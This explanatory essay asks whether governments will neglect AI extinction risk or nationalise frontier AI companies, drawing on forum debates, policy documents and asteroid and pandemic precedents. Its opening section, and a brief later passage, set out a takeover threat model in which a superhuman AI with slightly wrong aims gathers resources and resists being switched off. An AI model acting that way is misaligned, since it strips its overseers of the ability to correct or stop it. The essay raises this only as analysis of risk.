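# Will governments take extinction risk from AI seriously, and will they nationalise AI projects?

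## What is being predicted, and what counts as nationalisation

In December 2026, a few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). People in the field call them frontier AI companies, or labs. Several hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Since at least 2013, people who take that prospect seriously have held two opposed expectations of what governments will do about it.

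The neglect forecast is that governments will overlook the danger. Human extinction caused by a computer program sounds like the plot of a film, no voter has lived through anything like it, and officials will put off acting until it is too late. The takeover forecast is that a state will nationalise any AI project before it gets far, because no state will leave so much power in private hands. Brian Tomasik made that case early, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). The disagreement continues. Seth Herd, who writes on AI safety, reports in *Whether governments will control AGI is important* that he has met many specialists who feel certain that governments will not act in time to matter, and others who feel just as certain that they will.

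The fear of extinction starts with how AI models are made. Developers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A program adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the model will aim for in a new situation. Suppose a company trains a system that is better than every human at planning, persuasion, hacking and science, but whose aims differ a little from what its makers intended. More money and computers would help it achieve nearly any aim, and so would stopping anyone from switching it off. People who tried to switch it off would be up against a system better than they are at every skill they would need to succeed. Someone could also deliberately use an AI system to design a pandemic. In September 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called it "not unreasonable" to put the odds of human extinction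 through AI in the next ten years at one in ten, and Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what its makers intend, put the risk above 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. Such figures are personal judgements, since there are no past cases to count, and others put the chance near zero. President Trump, asked that same week whether he had concerns about extinction, said he had none.

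### A ladder of state control

From here on, nationalisation means a government taking ownership and control of a private company or its assets. This is an extreme measure, and governments have many milder ones. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, places seizure at the far end of a continuum and focuses instead on who holds the models, who may use them and who decides on their release. Eight steps cover most of this continuum, and each has a precedent outside AI.

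1. Informal pressure. Officials let a company know what they want and what might happen otherwise. When a foreign buyer sought U.S. Steel, the Trump administration made clear that it would not permit the sale unless the government got a stake, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts. Formally, the companies consented.
2. Purchasing. A big enough customer shapes what an industry makes. In the early 1960s the US Air Force and NASA bought most of the integrated circuits that American firms produced, for missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft.
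3. Security rules and export controls, the latter being rules that forbid or license the sale or transfer of a technology to foreigners. The US government tried to contain cryptography in this way and failed. It did somewhat better with missile technology, as *Whether governments will control AGI is important* points out.
4. Licensing. Nobody may run a nuclear power plant in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse or withdraw it.
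5. Power to direct production. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to raise output for the Korean War, as Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) explains. It lets the president put government orders first and direct some industrial production, and the government used it during the Covid pandemic to redirect medical supplies.
6. A minority stake. The Trump administration bought shares in the chipmaker Intel with money that Congress had set aside in 2022 for American semiconductor manufacturing. The Pentagon has bought into other companies since mid-2025 without ever making clear, Lawfare notes, which law allows it to.
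7. Full ownership. The British government took over the country's coal mines in 1947 and ran them through a public board.
8. A state monopoly with private work banned. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved nuclear materials and the plants that made them to the government. Private companies could not own a power reactor until Congress loosened the law in 1954.

Strictly, nationalisation means full government ownership. Soft nationalisation usually means that governments add more and more contracts, rules, security requirements or minority stakes while the companies stay private. A third camp expects governments to go no further than soft nationalisation.

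The order of the rungs is rough. A shareholder without votes may have less say over a company than a licensing office has, and the reach of a single law can be uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026) concludes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands, and that its ambiguities could favour either side. A government can also take control of a company without taking ownership. President Truman seized the American steel mills in 1952 against the wishes of their owners, who kept their shares throughout, and the Supreme Court overturned the seizure within two months.

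A state monopoly also doesn't require the government to take over a company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a government project that absorbs so much of the available computing power that nobody else can train a frontier model. Private companies would still exist under their current owners. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalisation as just one way to set up a national AI project, alongside a separate state-run effort and a public-private partnership. People who predict "nationalisation" and people who predict "government control" could therefore disagree about whose prediction had come true.

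### Seeing the power without seeing the danger

The neglect forecast is about whether a state takes the risk of extinction seriously, and the takeover forecast is about who ends up in charge of AI projects. Both could come true. A government can want AI badly because it is powerful, yet give little thought to whether anyone can control it.

The philosopher David Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government would try to prevent advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Tomasik, the best-known early exponent of the takeover forecast, quotes this exchange. He also gave some credence to the neglect forecast, as he thought it plausible that a government which took over AI development would botch it by failing to see the risks. President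 Trump's remarks in September 2026 were similar to the answer at West Point. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and dismissed the warnings as being about things that will not happen, as reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

The answers to the two questions combine into four possible outcomes. Here, a government "takes control" if officials, rather than company executives, make the final decisions about what the leading companies train and release, whether or not the state owns those companies.

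| | State takes control | Companies stay in control |
|---|---|---|
| State attends to extinction risk | Cautious state project | Safety rules for private companies |
| State does not attend to it | State race | Private race |

In a cautious state project, the government takes charge partly to slow or stop AI development. To succeed, it would probably have to prevent unauthorised work elsewhere by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. Having fewer independent projects lowers the chance that one of them will be reckless, but it also concentrates a great deal of power in whoever runs the state project.

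In the outcome "safety rules for private companies", the state takes the danger seriously and responds with testing, disclosure and legal limits, while executives still decide what to build. The response may still be inadequate, since the rules could range from ones strict enough to halt a dangerous training run to reporting requirements that produce only unread reports. A licensing regime with a real power of refusal is a borderline case between this cell and the one to its left.

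If a government runs the project itself, the West Point cadets' reasoning leads to the state race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended something close to this, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* quotes that recommendation and warns that a centralised project run without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. A takeover in this row need not be a race, though. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want public ownership because the companies have come to guard investor value over the public interest. A government could act on that complaint about profit and democracy without believing in extinction risk.

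In the private race, companies compete and the state stands aside or encourages them. This is the only one of the four scenarios in which the neglect forecast is right and the takeover forecast is wrong. Both forecasts would be right in a state race, and both would be wrong if governments set safety rules for private companies. Evidence that officials are paying attention to AI therefore does little to settle either forecast unless it shows whether they are responding to its power or its danger. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* concludes that someone who alerts a government to the power of AGI has not necessarily alerted it to the danger.

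### Three chances multiplied

The takeover forecast, taken strictly as a forecast of ownership, contains three claims. The state must notice in time that AI matters enough to act on. Having noticed, it must want to own the companies, when cheaper means of control are to hand. And, wanting that, it must be able to get it. The chance of nationalisation is the product of the three, provided that each is the chance given that the earlier steps have happened:

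P(nationalised) = P(notices) × P(wants ownership, given that it notices) × P(gets it, given both)

With illustrative probabilities, the chance of nationalisation is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.22, or about one in five, even though the state will probably notice the risk and would probably succeed if it tried to nationalise. The rows below change one or more of these factors to fit different views, and their figures are also illustrative.

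| View | Notices in time | Wants ownership | Gets it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| Governments notice too late | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Takeover is nearly certain | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Governments control without owning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Seizure fails or ruins the company | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Three of these views share only the prediction that nationalisation is unlikely. In one, nobody in government is paying attention to AI. In another, the government has most of what it wants and sees no need to own shares in AI companies.

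The neglect camp disputes all or part of the first factor. Someone who expects officials to miss only the danger can still give it a high number. A commenter on the forum post *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* argues that officials cannot have understood, because if they really believed companies were about to build something able to upset the balance of power, they would nationalise it or ban it at once. This follows only if noticing leads almost automatically to seizure or a ban, which people who expect control without ownership deny. According to the Cairo Review, the most likely American arrangement resembles the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. A state that can get this much control without ownership has less reason to buy or seize the companies.

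On the third factor, the high estimate starts from the state's hard power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* observes that a government begins with far more of it than any company, can watch what the company does and can step in when it grows too strong. Soldiers can occupy a data centre, but it is less clear what the state would own afterwards. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier AI company, works through an invented case in which the Pentagon compels a company to remove a model's refusals. The company delivers, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave, rich enough not to mind losing their shares. Investors lower their valuation of the company because of political risk, it can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered, and the government rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified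 work. By the end, the state controls a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

This is only a story, but one real case gives it some support. Meta hired leading researchers away from its competitors at enormous pay and still had not caught up when jhallard wrote. The story is most convincing when a government pressures one company in peacetime and the staff can move to another. If the state took over every frontier company at once, or acted during a war, they would have far fewer places to go. The legal obstacles may also shrink in those circumstances. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that courts could not resolve quickly, but jhallard assumes that a government will change the rules if it thinks the stakes are high enough.

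This means that multiplying the three factors can mislead, because one event can raise all of them together. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI disaster that everyone can see. If it happens, the three chances are 1, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.63. If it doesn't, they are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.03. The overall chance of nationalisation is the average of the two products, 0.33. But multiplying the average of each factor (0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, as in the worked example) gives 0.22. Anyone who estimates each factor for an ordinary future and then multiplies will get too low a figure, because much of the probability of nationalisation lies in unusual futures.

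### How far is "far"?

To test the claim that no project can get far before a state takes it over, we need to specify where "far" begins. The neglect forecast likewise needs a date for "too late". There are three reasonable candidates for the cutoff.

On the earliest reading, the forecast is that governments will take over AI projects once the projects succeed commercially. Read that way, it has already failed. Bloomberg Law described Anthropic as a $380 billion company in February 2026, and months later The Cairo Review still judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation.

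A later threshold is AI that automates AI research. Once models can do the work of the people who build them, each generation can speed up the next, and a lead of a few months might grow into one that no rival can close. A state that wants to act before private owners hold such a lead would have to do so around then. That moment may be near. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and gave this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, as a reason, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The threshold will be hard to date, because better coding models already help the companies build their successors and there is no agreed definition of when help becomes automation.

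The last candidate is artificial superintelligence (ASI). The forum post *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* argues that governments need not build AGI to control it, because they hold a monopoly on force and would have to be very slow not to notice in time. *AI researchers don't understand the state*, by the pseudonymous writer testdrivenzen, argues that a lab that means to win and keep the world safe must at some stage stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. This amounts to gaining control of every government on Earth, and it is hard to see why governments would let it.

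The takeover forecast is easiest to believe with this threshold, but also least informative, since a seizure one week before superintelligence would make it correct. By then, the decisions that affect extinction risk might already have been made. Official terminology won't help identify when AI reaches superintelligence, because Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that US documents would call AI "super intelligence" from then on (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

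## The case that governments will ignore the risk until too late

Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk named a few ways a private AI project might escape a government takeover, such as its developers staying in hiding. In 2013 a reader added that governments might overlook what AI could do until it was too late. The reader wrote that most governments were still in the process of noticing the internet. Probably nobody in government had the job of noticing that AI might be dangerous, the reader argued, so it was entirely possible that nobody would notice.

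Governments could overlook the risk even if their officials are capable. A health ministry learns of a flu outbreak because it pays people to count cases. If no office has the job of watching for a danger, thousands of officials can each know a little about it and reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it.

### The puzzle of December 2021

By 2021, ignorance was a less convincing explanation for governments' inaction. Several companies were openly trying to build AGI. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how such a machine might escape human control, had been a bestseller in 2014, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had both spoken publicly about the subject. In *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?*, Gooen (2021) wrote that officials could be expected to take an interest if a company announced that it was building a private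 nuclear arsenal, or software that could break into any computer on the planet. Yet a company that announced plans for AGI was treated like any other exciting AI business. Gooen admitted to being no expert on government, but could think of many public signs that a worried government would give, and had seen almost none. Readers offered a range of explanations on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, where the post appeared.

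Gooen guessed that officials dismissed talk of AGI as overconfident marketing. When the post reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, most commenters called AGI a pipe dream. One forum reader, who worked in data science, had never met anyone outside the effective altruism movement who seriously believed that superintelligent computers could take over the world within decades. Investors hadn't seemed to believe it either, since they had valued DeepMind at only $400 million in 2014. If Gooen was right, officials shared the opinion of nearly everyone they might have asked.

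Documents from 2016 support that explanation. The White House science office held a workshop on the safety and control of AI that June and published a report on the future of the technology in October. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, reproduces the main passages in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The White House officials described how a machine might design better machines until people lost control, with human extinction as the worst outcome. They concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because experts in private companies agreed that general AI was at least decades away and because the right near-term policies would be almost the same in any case. President Obama told *Wired* that if general AI did begin to appear over three or five decades, "our kids, or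 our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out.

So the US government had noticed the danger five years before Gooen's post and had put off dealing with it. In submissions that MIRI also collected, the main scientific society for AI had told officials that most researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, and the US Chamber of Commerce had told them that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, guessed that the officials were too clever to believe their own modest account of the technology and gave it to avoid alarming the public. His guess is hard to rule out, but the submissions are enough to explain the delay without it.

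The officials cited a survey that undercut their own reasoning. Half of the AI researchers in it thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, within the career of a young civil servant. The officials had confused a distant danger with an unlikely one. The philosopher Huw Price, who had also written to the White House in 2016, later argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An even chance of human-level AI by 2040, with extinction among the possible results, does not come close to meeting that standard.

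### Mars colonies and fusion power

Jackson Wagner, another reader of the post, compared AGI to other ambitious plans by private companies. SpaceX planned to settle Mars, cryptocurrency firms hoped to replace national currencies, and nuclear fusion companies had raised billions of dollars to make electricity almost free. Governments had shown surprisingly little interest in any of these plans, considering what success would mean, and officials might have seen AGI as another of them.

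A reader called Taymon replied that governments were being quite sensible about most of these technologies. They took SpaceX's rockets seriously but ignored its plan for a Mars colony, which probably wouldn't happen and wouldn't matter much to national security if it did. They worried about cryptocurrency being used for tax evasion, but saw no realistic chance of it replacing the dollar. Fusion, Taymon argued, had disappointed people so often that nobody wanted to look stupid by believing in it again.

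Taymon's version fits what governments were doing about AI in 2021. They had begun to write rules about biased algorithms and personal data, but another reader found that the US government's AI website did not contain the term "AGI". Officials dealt with what the technology already did and disregarded what its makers hoped it would do. This habit works well when mistakes do little harm. If someone does settle Mars, governments will have years to decide what they think about it. With AGI, the habit is safe only if a government can still step in once the makers' hopes start to come true. One commenter thought officials assumed they could, since the authorities had shut down several successful digital currencies before Bitcoin and could presumably shut down a company's servers too. People who fear extinction doubt that assumption because they expect a sufficiently capable system to resist being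 switched off.

### Distance, elections and divided powers

Haydn Belfield, whom Gooen introduced as someone who worked directly in the field, thought governments were about as interested in AI as in satellites. Belfield attributed their lack of attention to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, being several decades away, because governments plan badly over such periods. Belfield expected them to pay more attention as it came closer, as they had with nuclear energy and cryptography. Greg Colbourn objected that one respected forecast put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%, and argued that anybody who heard that aliens had a 10% chance of landing within fifteen years would start preparing at once. David Manheim doubted this, and expected governments to respond "by fighting about it and commissioning studies" even if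 they had reliable evidence that the aliens would arrive in ten years.

Belfield's prediction has held up fairly well so far. By March 2026 the US intelligence agencies had made AI a major theme of their yearly threat assessment, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The remaining case for neglect is narrower, that governments will pay attention but too late. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* summarises a reason to expect this, which Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt gave in 2012. They thought regulation might have to wait for a "Sputnik moment", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to the public and to politicians. It might not take long after that to build full human-level AGI, while a new kind of arms control treaty would take considerably longer to negotiate.

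Others in the thread blamed elections. A reader called Mjreard wrote that a politician who wants to do something good has to find allies and win the next vote, and that voters and allies care even less about the distant future than the politician does. In Mjreard's view, people would discuss superintelligence at dinner parties and buy books about it, but nobody would act on it. An official who raised extinction risk could also seem to be working against the public interest, because many people in AI policy thought such talk distracted from real harms.

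Elections can't fully explain why governments are slow to act on the risk. If they did, governments that don't face elections should have acted first, and nobody in the thread could name one that had. Career military and intelligence officials don't face voters either.

Manheim thought the question was badly posed because the government does not act as a single person. If the Defense Department saw something alarming at an American company, it could hardly respond in public, least of all in a way that looked like interference in business. The FBI could enforce only existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission could write rules and was already drafting some, but only for particular uses of AI. Congress had the power to deal with the whole problem, but Manheim considered it "fundamentally broken". He added that such limits on government power are part of what separates a liberal state from a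 dictatorship.

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published three months earlier, shows the same difficulty. In it, ministers said they took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. They also left the regulation of AI to existing bodies, each with its own field, such as data protection, competition or medicines, and conceded that some issues could "fall between the gaps". Manheim's explanation covers this case and disbelief does not, because the government had put its concern in writing and still had no office with the duty and the power to act on it. The case also strengthens the reply of 2013, since someone must be responsible for acting on a risk as well as for noticing it.

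### A public good with no precedent

Economists have a more general reason to expect neglect. Protection from extinction is about as pure a public good as there could be, because its provider cannot exclude anyone and protecting one person leaves no less protection for others. If the United States prevents an AI catastrophe, Portugal is as safe as if it had paid half the cost. Each government pays for all of its own efforts but gets only its own citizens' share of the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

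*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) treats extinction risk as a cause of impatience. If humanity had a 1% chance of dying out every year, the chance that anyone would be alive to enjoy a benefit fifty years from now would be about 60% (0.99 to the power of 50). Long-term investments, including investments in survival, would then be worth less, so a greater danger would weaken the incentive to prevent it. But this effect can only work on people who already believe the danger is large. It might explain paralysis in a government that agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, but not in one that dismissed the danger as science fiction.

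Psychology probably matters more. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates it with the letter R. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the opposite because words that begin with R are easier to think of. The heuristic also leads people to overestimate rare causes of death, but for human extinction there are no examples to recall.

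*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) builds a theory on that difference. In the tragedy of the commons, many people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, but they can see the damage and learn to cooperate. The "uncommons" are catastrophes so rare that nobody gets the chance to learn. Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar, names three forces that lead people to neglect them. First, a risk seems unreal when people have no past case to recall. Second, concern does not keep pace with the number of possible victims, so a billion deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a million. Third, the threat of punishment deters nobody if the disaster would destroy the courts. Wiener therefore predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public worries more than experts about ordinary, well-remembered dangers.

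Wiener's prediction fails for AI in 2016 because his theory assumes that someone has already settled whether the danger is real. The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI told the White House that films and celebrities had made parts of the public afraid of superhuman machines, and that most experts did not share this fear. Without a past case to study, the experts couldn't agree on whether there was a danger, and officials who followed the majority had no reason to act.

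### What ordinary cost-benefit rules would allow

Reducing extinction risk passes the tests that governments apply to other spending, so those tests don't explain why governments neglect it. American agencies put a price on small risks of death, mostly by looking at how much extra pay people demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $13 million to save, on average, one life. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The $13 million is the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, $11.8 million, roughly adjusted for inflation since then.

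There are about 340 million Americans. If a programme lowers the chance that all of them die by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand, its value by this method is

340 million × $13 million × 0.001 ≈ $4.4 trillion.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley do this calculation more carefully. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. Using published estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in one of these in the next ten years at about 1%, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures, including better vaccines, arms control and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. The package's value depends on the assumptions, but it exceeds the cost under all of those given below.

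| Assumptions | Value to Americans |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies; risk falls by 0.1 points; $13 million per life; no discount | $4.4 trillion |
| The same, with benefits ten years away discounted at 7% a year | $2.2 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious: 5 billion deaths, 0.1 points, $7 million, 7% | $646 billion |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred: 5 billion deaths, 0.5 points, $11.8 million, 3% | $8 trillion |

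None of this depends on concern for unborn generations, which many voters don't share. The public-good argument also applies only to some measures. On the cautious assumptions, the United States would reject a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 points, although a group of countries that split the bill would gain. But the $400 billion package is worth buying even if the United States pays the whole bill. Waiting for others to pay is therefore a poor policy for the United States, where most of the frontier companies are, though it is sensible for Portugal.

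The 0.1 is the doubtful number, because nobody can measure how much a research grant lowers the chance of extinction. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like this one, differing only in the things we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in every thousand. An official who put the figure at one in ten million would value the package's reduction in extinction risk at about $440 million, and would reject nearly all of the spending. However, an official would have to be extremely pessimistic to reach that conclusion. The share for AI safety and governance might cost $10 billion over the decade, and on the simple sum above it pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 440,000. That sum counts only money spent. A government that slowed AI development would also have to count the delay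 to medicines and other products, and that calculation could come out either way.

Ordinary cost-benefit rules therefore don't explain why governments neglect research and preparation. Agencies apply these rules mainly to regulations that somebody has already proposed, so if nobody has the job of proposing one, they never do the calculation.

### Asteroids

The US Congress has, however, acted on an extinction risk that no living person has seen. In 1998 it told the space agency NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least one kilometre across within ten years. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*, an object of that class probably killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers reached the target in a little over a decade. A second law, which took effect on 30 December 2005, set a harder target of finding, by 2020, 90%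 of the objects at least 140 metres across, which are big enough to devastate a region. It also made NASA clearly responsible for the search by making it one of the agency's seven stated purposes.

Congress gave NASA no extra money for the second search, and *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) describes how the work struggled for five years. In 2013, the year a meteor about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, NASA's head told Congress that an impact was nothing to worry about in the near term. *Heaven Can't Wait* (Marks, 2015) opens its critique of the policy with that remark. Even so, NASA's planetary defence budget grew more than fortyfold in ten years, from a few million dollars a year to around $150 million. By January 2019 astronomers had found about 40% of the 140-metre objects.

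They missed the 2020 deadline because no telescope was sensitive enough to spot such faint objects far from Earth, according to Mainzer's testimony to Congress (*Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, 2025). NASA is building a space telescope to find them, and in May 2025 its launch was about two and a half years away. The NASA Office of Inspector General expects the telescope to complete the survey within 10 to 12 years of operation (*NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, 2025). That would be around the end of the 2030s, nearly twenty years late. It is also unclear who would deflect an asteroid. In 2008 Congress asked the White House to recommend an agency for the task, but Congress had received no answer by 2021, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission*.

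This is still a counterexample to the idea that governments cannot take extinction seriously, but several things made it easy to act. Astronomers agree on the physics, and once they have tracked an object for long enough they can calculate whether it will hit the Earth. There was also a visible precedent in 1994, when pieces of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark scars, which The Planetary Society's *The Planetary Report* shows in photographs. In the 2005 law (*42 USC 16691*), Congress cited the extinction of the dinosaurs and objects that astronomers had discovered only days before their closest approach. The search cost very little relative to a national budget. And no company makes money from asteroids that might hit the Earth, so none lobbied against the search.

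### Pandemics before and after Covid-19

Pandemics had most of these advantages too. Long before 2020, biologists agreed that another would come, the influenza of 1918 had killed tens of millions of people, and no industry stood to gain from an outbreak. Governments prepared badly anyway. If people act on dangers they remember, governments should have prepared better after Covid-19.

Shulman and Thornley report that in 2020 economists estimated COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion and projected 625,000 American deaths. Confirmed deaths have since passed 1.2 million. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The Biden administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years, or less than $18 billion a year, to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. In December 2021, with the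 pandemic still going on, Wagner noted that governments were mostly not paying for better ventilation, more protective equipment or vaccines made in advance against likely viruses, though none of these needed a scientific breakthrough. Taymon, who had defended official attitudes to Mars and cryptocurrency, called this plain incompetence.

Remembering a disaster is not enough to make governments work to prevent the next one. After the hijackings of September 2001, the United States spent heavily for two decades to prevent another, but after Covid-19, officials held inquiries for a few years and then moved on. One likely reason for the difference is that governments can identify and pursue hijackers, but have nobody to fight in a pandemic. If terrorists used an AI model to make a weapon, governments might react as the United States did after 2001. If a company's own system caused the harm by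 accident, they might respond as they did to Covid-19.

| | Asteroids | Pandemics | Extinction through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree on the danger? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a visible precedent? | Craters, the scars on Jupiter | 1918, Covid-19 | None |
| What would action cost per year? | Around $150 million | About $18 billion (the US request) | Perhaps $1 billion for research, far more to slow development |
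| Does an industry object? | No | Hardly | Often |
| Can the work be finished? | Yes, when the catalogue is complete | No | Unclear |

AI shares one of the asteroid survey's advantages, low cost, but only for research. Every stronger measure affects some of the richest companies in the world. Not all of their leaders resist, and Anthropic has asked for the option of a pause. But a member of Congress who wants to slow AI down has to answer concerns about jobs, investment and losing to China, which nobody had to do for asteroids.

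The asteroid survey was also less urgent. Large impacts are so rare that a twenty-year delay adds almost nothing to the danger. If Congress had taken up AI in 2016 at the same pace, with a mandate but no money for five years and a deadline missed by two decades, it would have finished well after 2040. In the survey that the White House report cited, half of the researchers thought human-level AI was at least as likely as not by that year.

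## The case that no AI project can get far without being nationalised

Governments have seldom needed much persuading to pay for weapons, which give a country power over others. Asteroid surveys and vaccine stockpiles only protect it. The forecast that governments will nationalise AI projects relies on this willingness to pay for military power. For it to come true, officials need only believe that AI could decide a war, not that it could cause extinction.

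1. AI will become a decisive military technology, so that a country with the best AI can dominate countries without it.
2. States will notice this before a private company can use AI to put itself beyond their reach.
3. States do not leave decisive military technology in private hands.
4. States have the power to take it.
5. Therefore a state will take over any private AI project before it gets far.

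Few people who expect superintelligence doubt that it would matter in war, and it is hard to deny that a state can overpower a company on its own soil, although law and economics may make this slow and expensive. The neglect camp disputes the claim that states will notice. But the argument depends most on the claim that states do not leave such technology in private hands. Without it, the argument shows only that governments will care a great deal about AI, which they could do without nationalising it. The Pentagon cares about fighter jets, for example, but buys them from Lockheed Martin.

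### Tomasik's three exceptions

Brian Tomasik argued in a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, last updated in 2016, that only "very naive" militaries would let private AI research go on indefinitely. He expected the US military to confiscate the project at some point from a company like Google or Facebook. He cited the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the US government makes technical breakthroughs when it really tries. He also quoted Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who expected governments to put in more resources than any private company could once they got serious about superhuman machines.

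Tomasik was more cautious than many people who repeat the argument. He thought it "reasonably likely" that governments would end up controlling AI development, "or at least partner closely with Google". He named three ways a private project might avoid government control: its developers could stay hidden, they could move to a country where nobody would take them over, or the AI could improve so suddenly that nobody anticipated it.

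Hiding an AI project from governments looked easier in 2013 than it does now. In the replies to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, James Miller quoted from his book *Singularity Rising*, in which an American president despairs of spying on a Chinese AI programme because it employs only twenty software engineers. Another reader feared that a superhuman AI might eventually need no more than a few programmers in a few rooms. Frontier AI has instead turned out to need warehouses full of chips. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose *AI data centers* compares the power they consume to that of small cities, tracks these sites through satellite pictures and building permits. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used such pictures to study a campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment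 and had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a small research group can learn that much about a Chinese company from satellite pictures, the US government can certainly find a data centre in its own country.

A developer might do better by spreading its work across small sites or sharing a large one with other customers. Sites that use less than 100 megawatts are harder to find, Epoch AI (2026) warns, and together they can provide a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists four companies that use the Tennessee site, including Anthropic and the chips' owner, SpaceXAI. A satellite picture can't show which of them is training what. So a developer has almost no chance of hiding that a frontier project exists, but it can much more easily hide what its latest model can do.

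Moving abroad has become a less promising way to escape nationalisation. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, Epoch counted more than 60 giant AI data centres in operation or under construction, with about 27% of the world's AI computing power. Most are in the United States and three are in China, even though Epoch sets a lower size threshold for sites outside the United States. A company could fly a copy of its model out of the country on a few drives, but not its data centres, so it would need a host country that had enough computing power, could defy the US government and would leave the company alone. China may be strong enough, but a company trying to avoid state control would not go there. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power, and a government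 that agrees has good reason to want control over any AI company that moves to its country. Tomasik himself suspected that other countries would stop such an escape.

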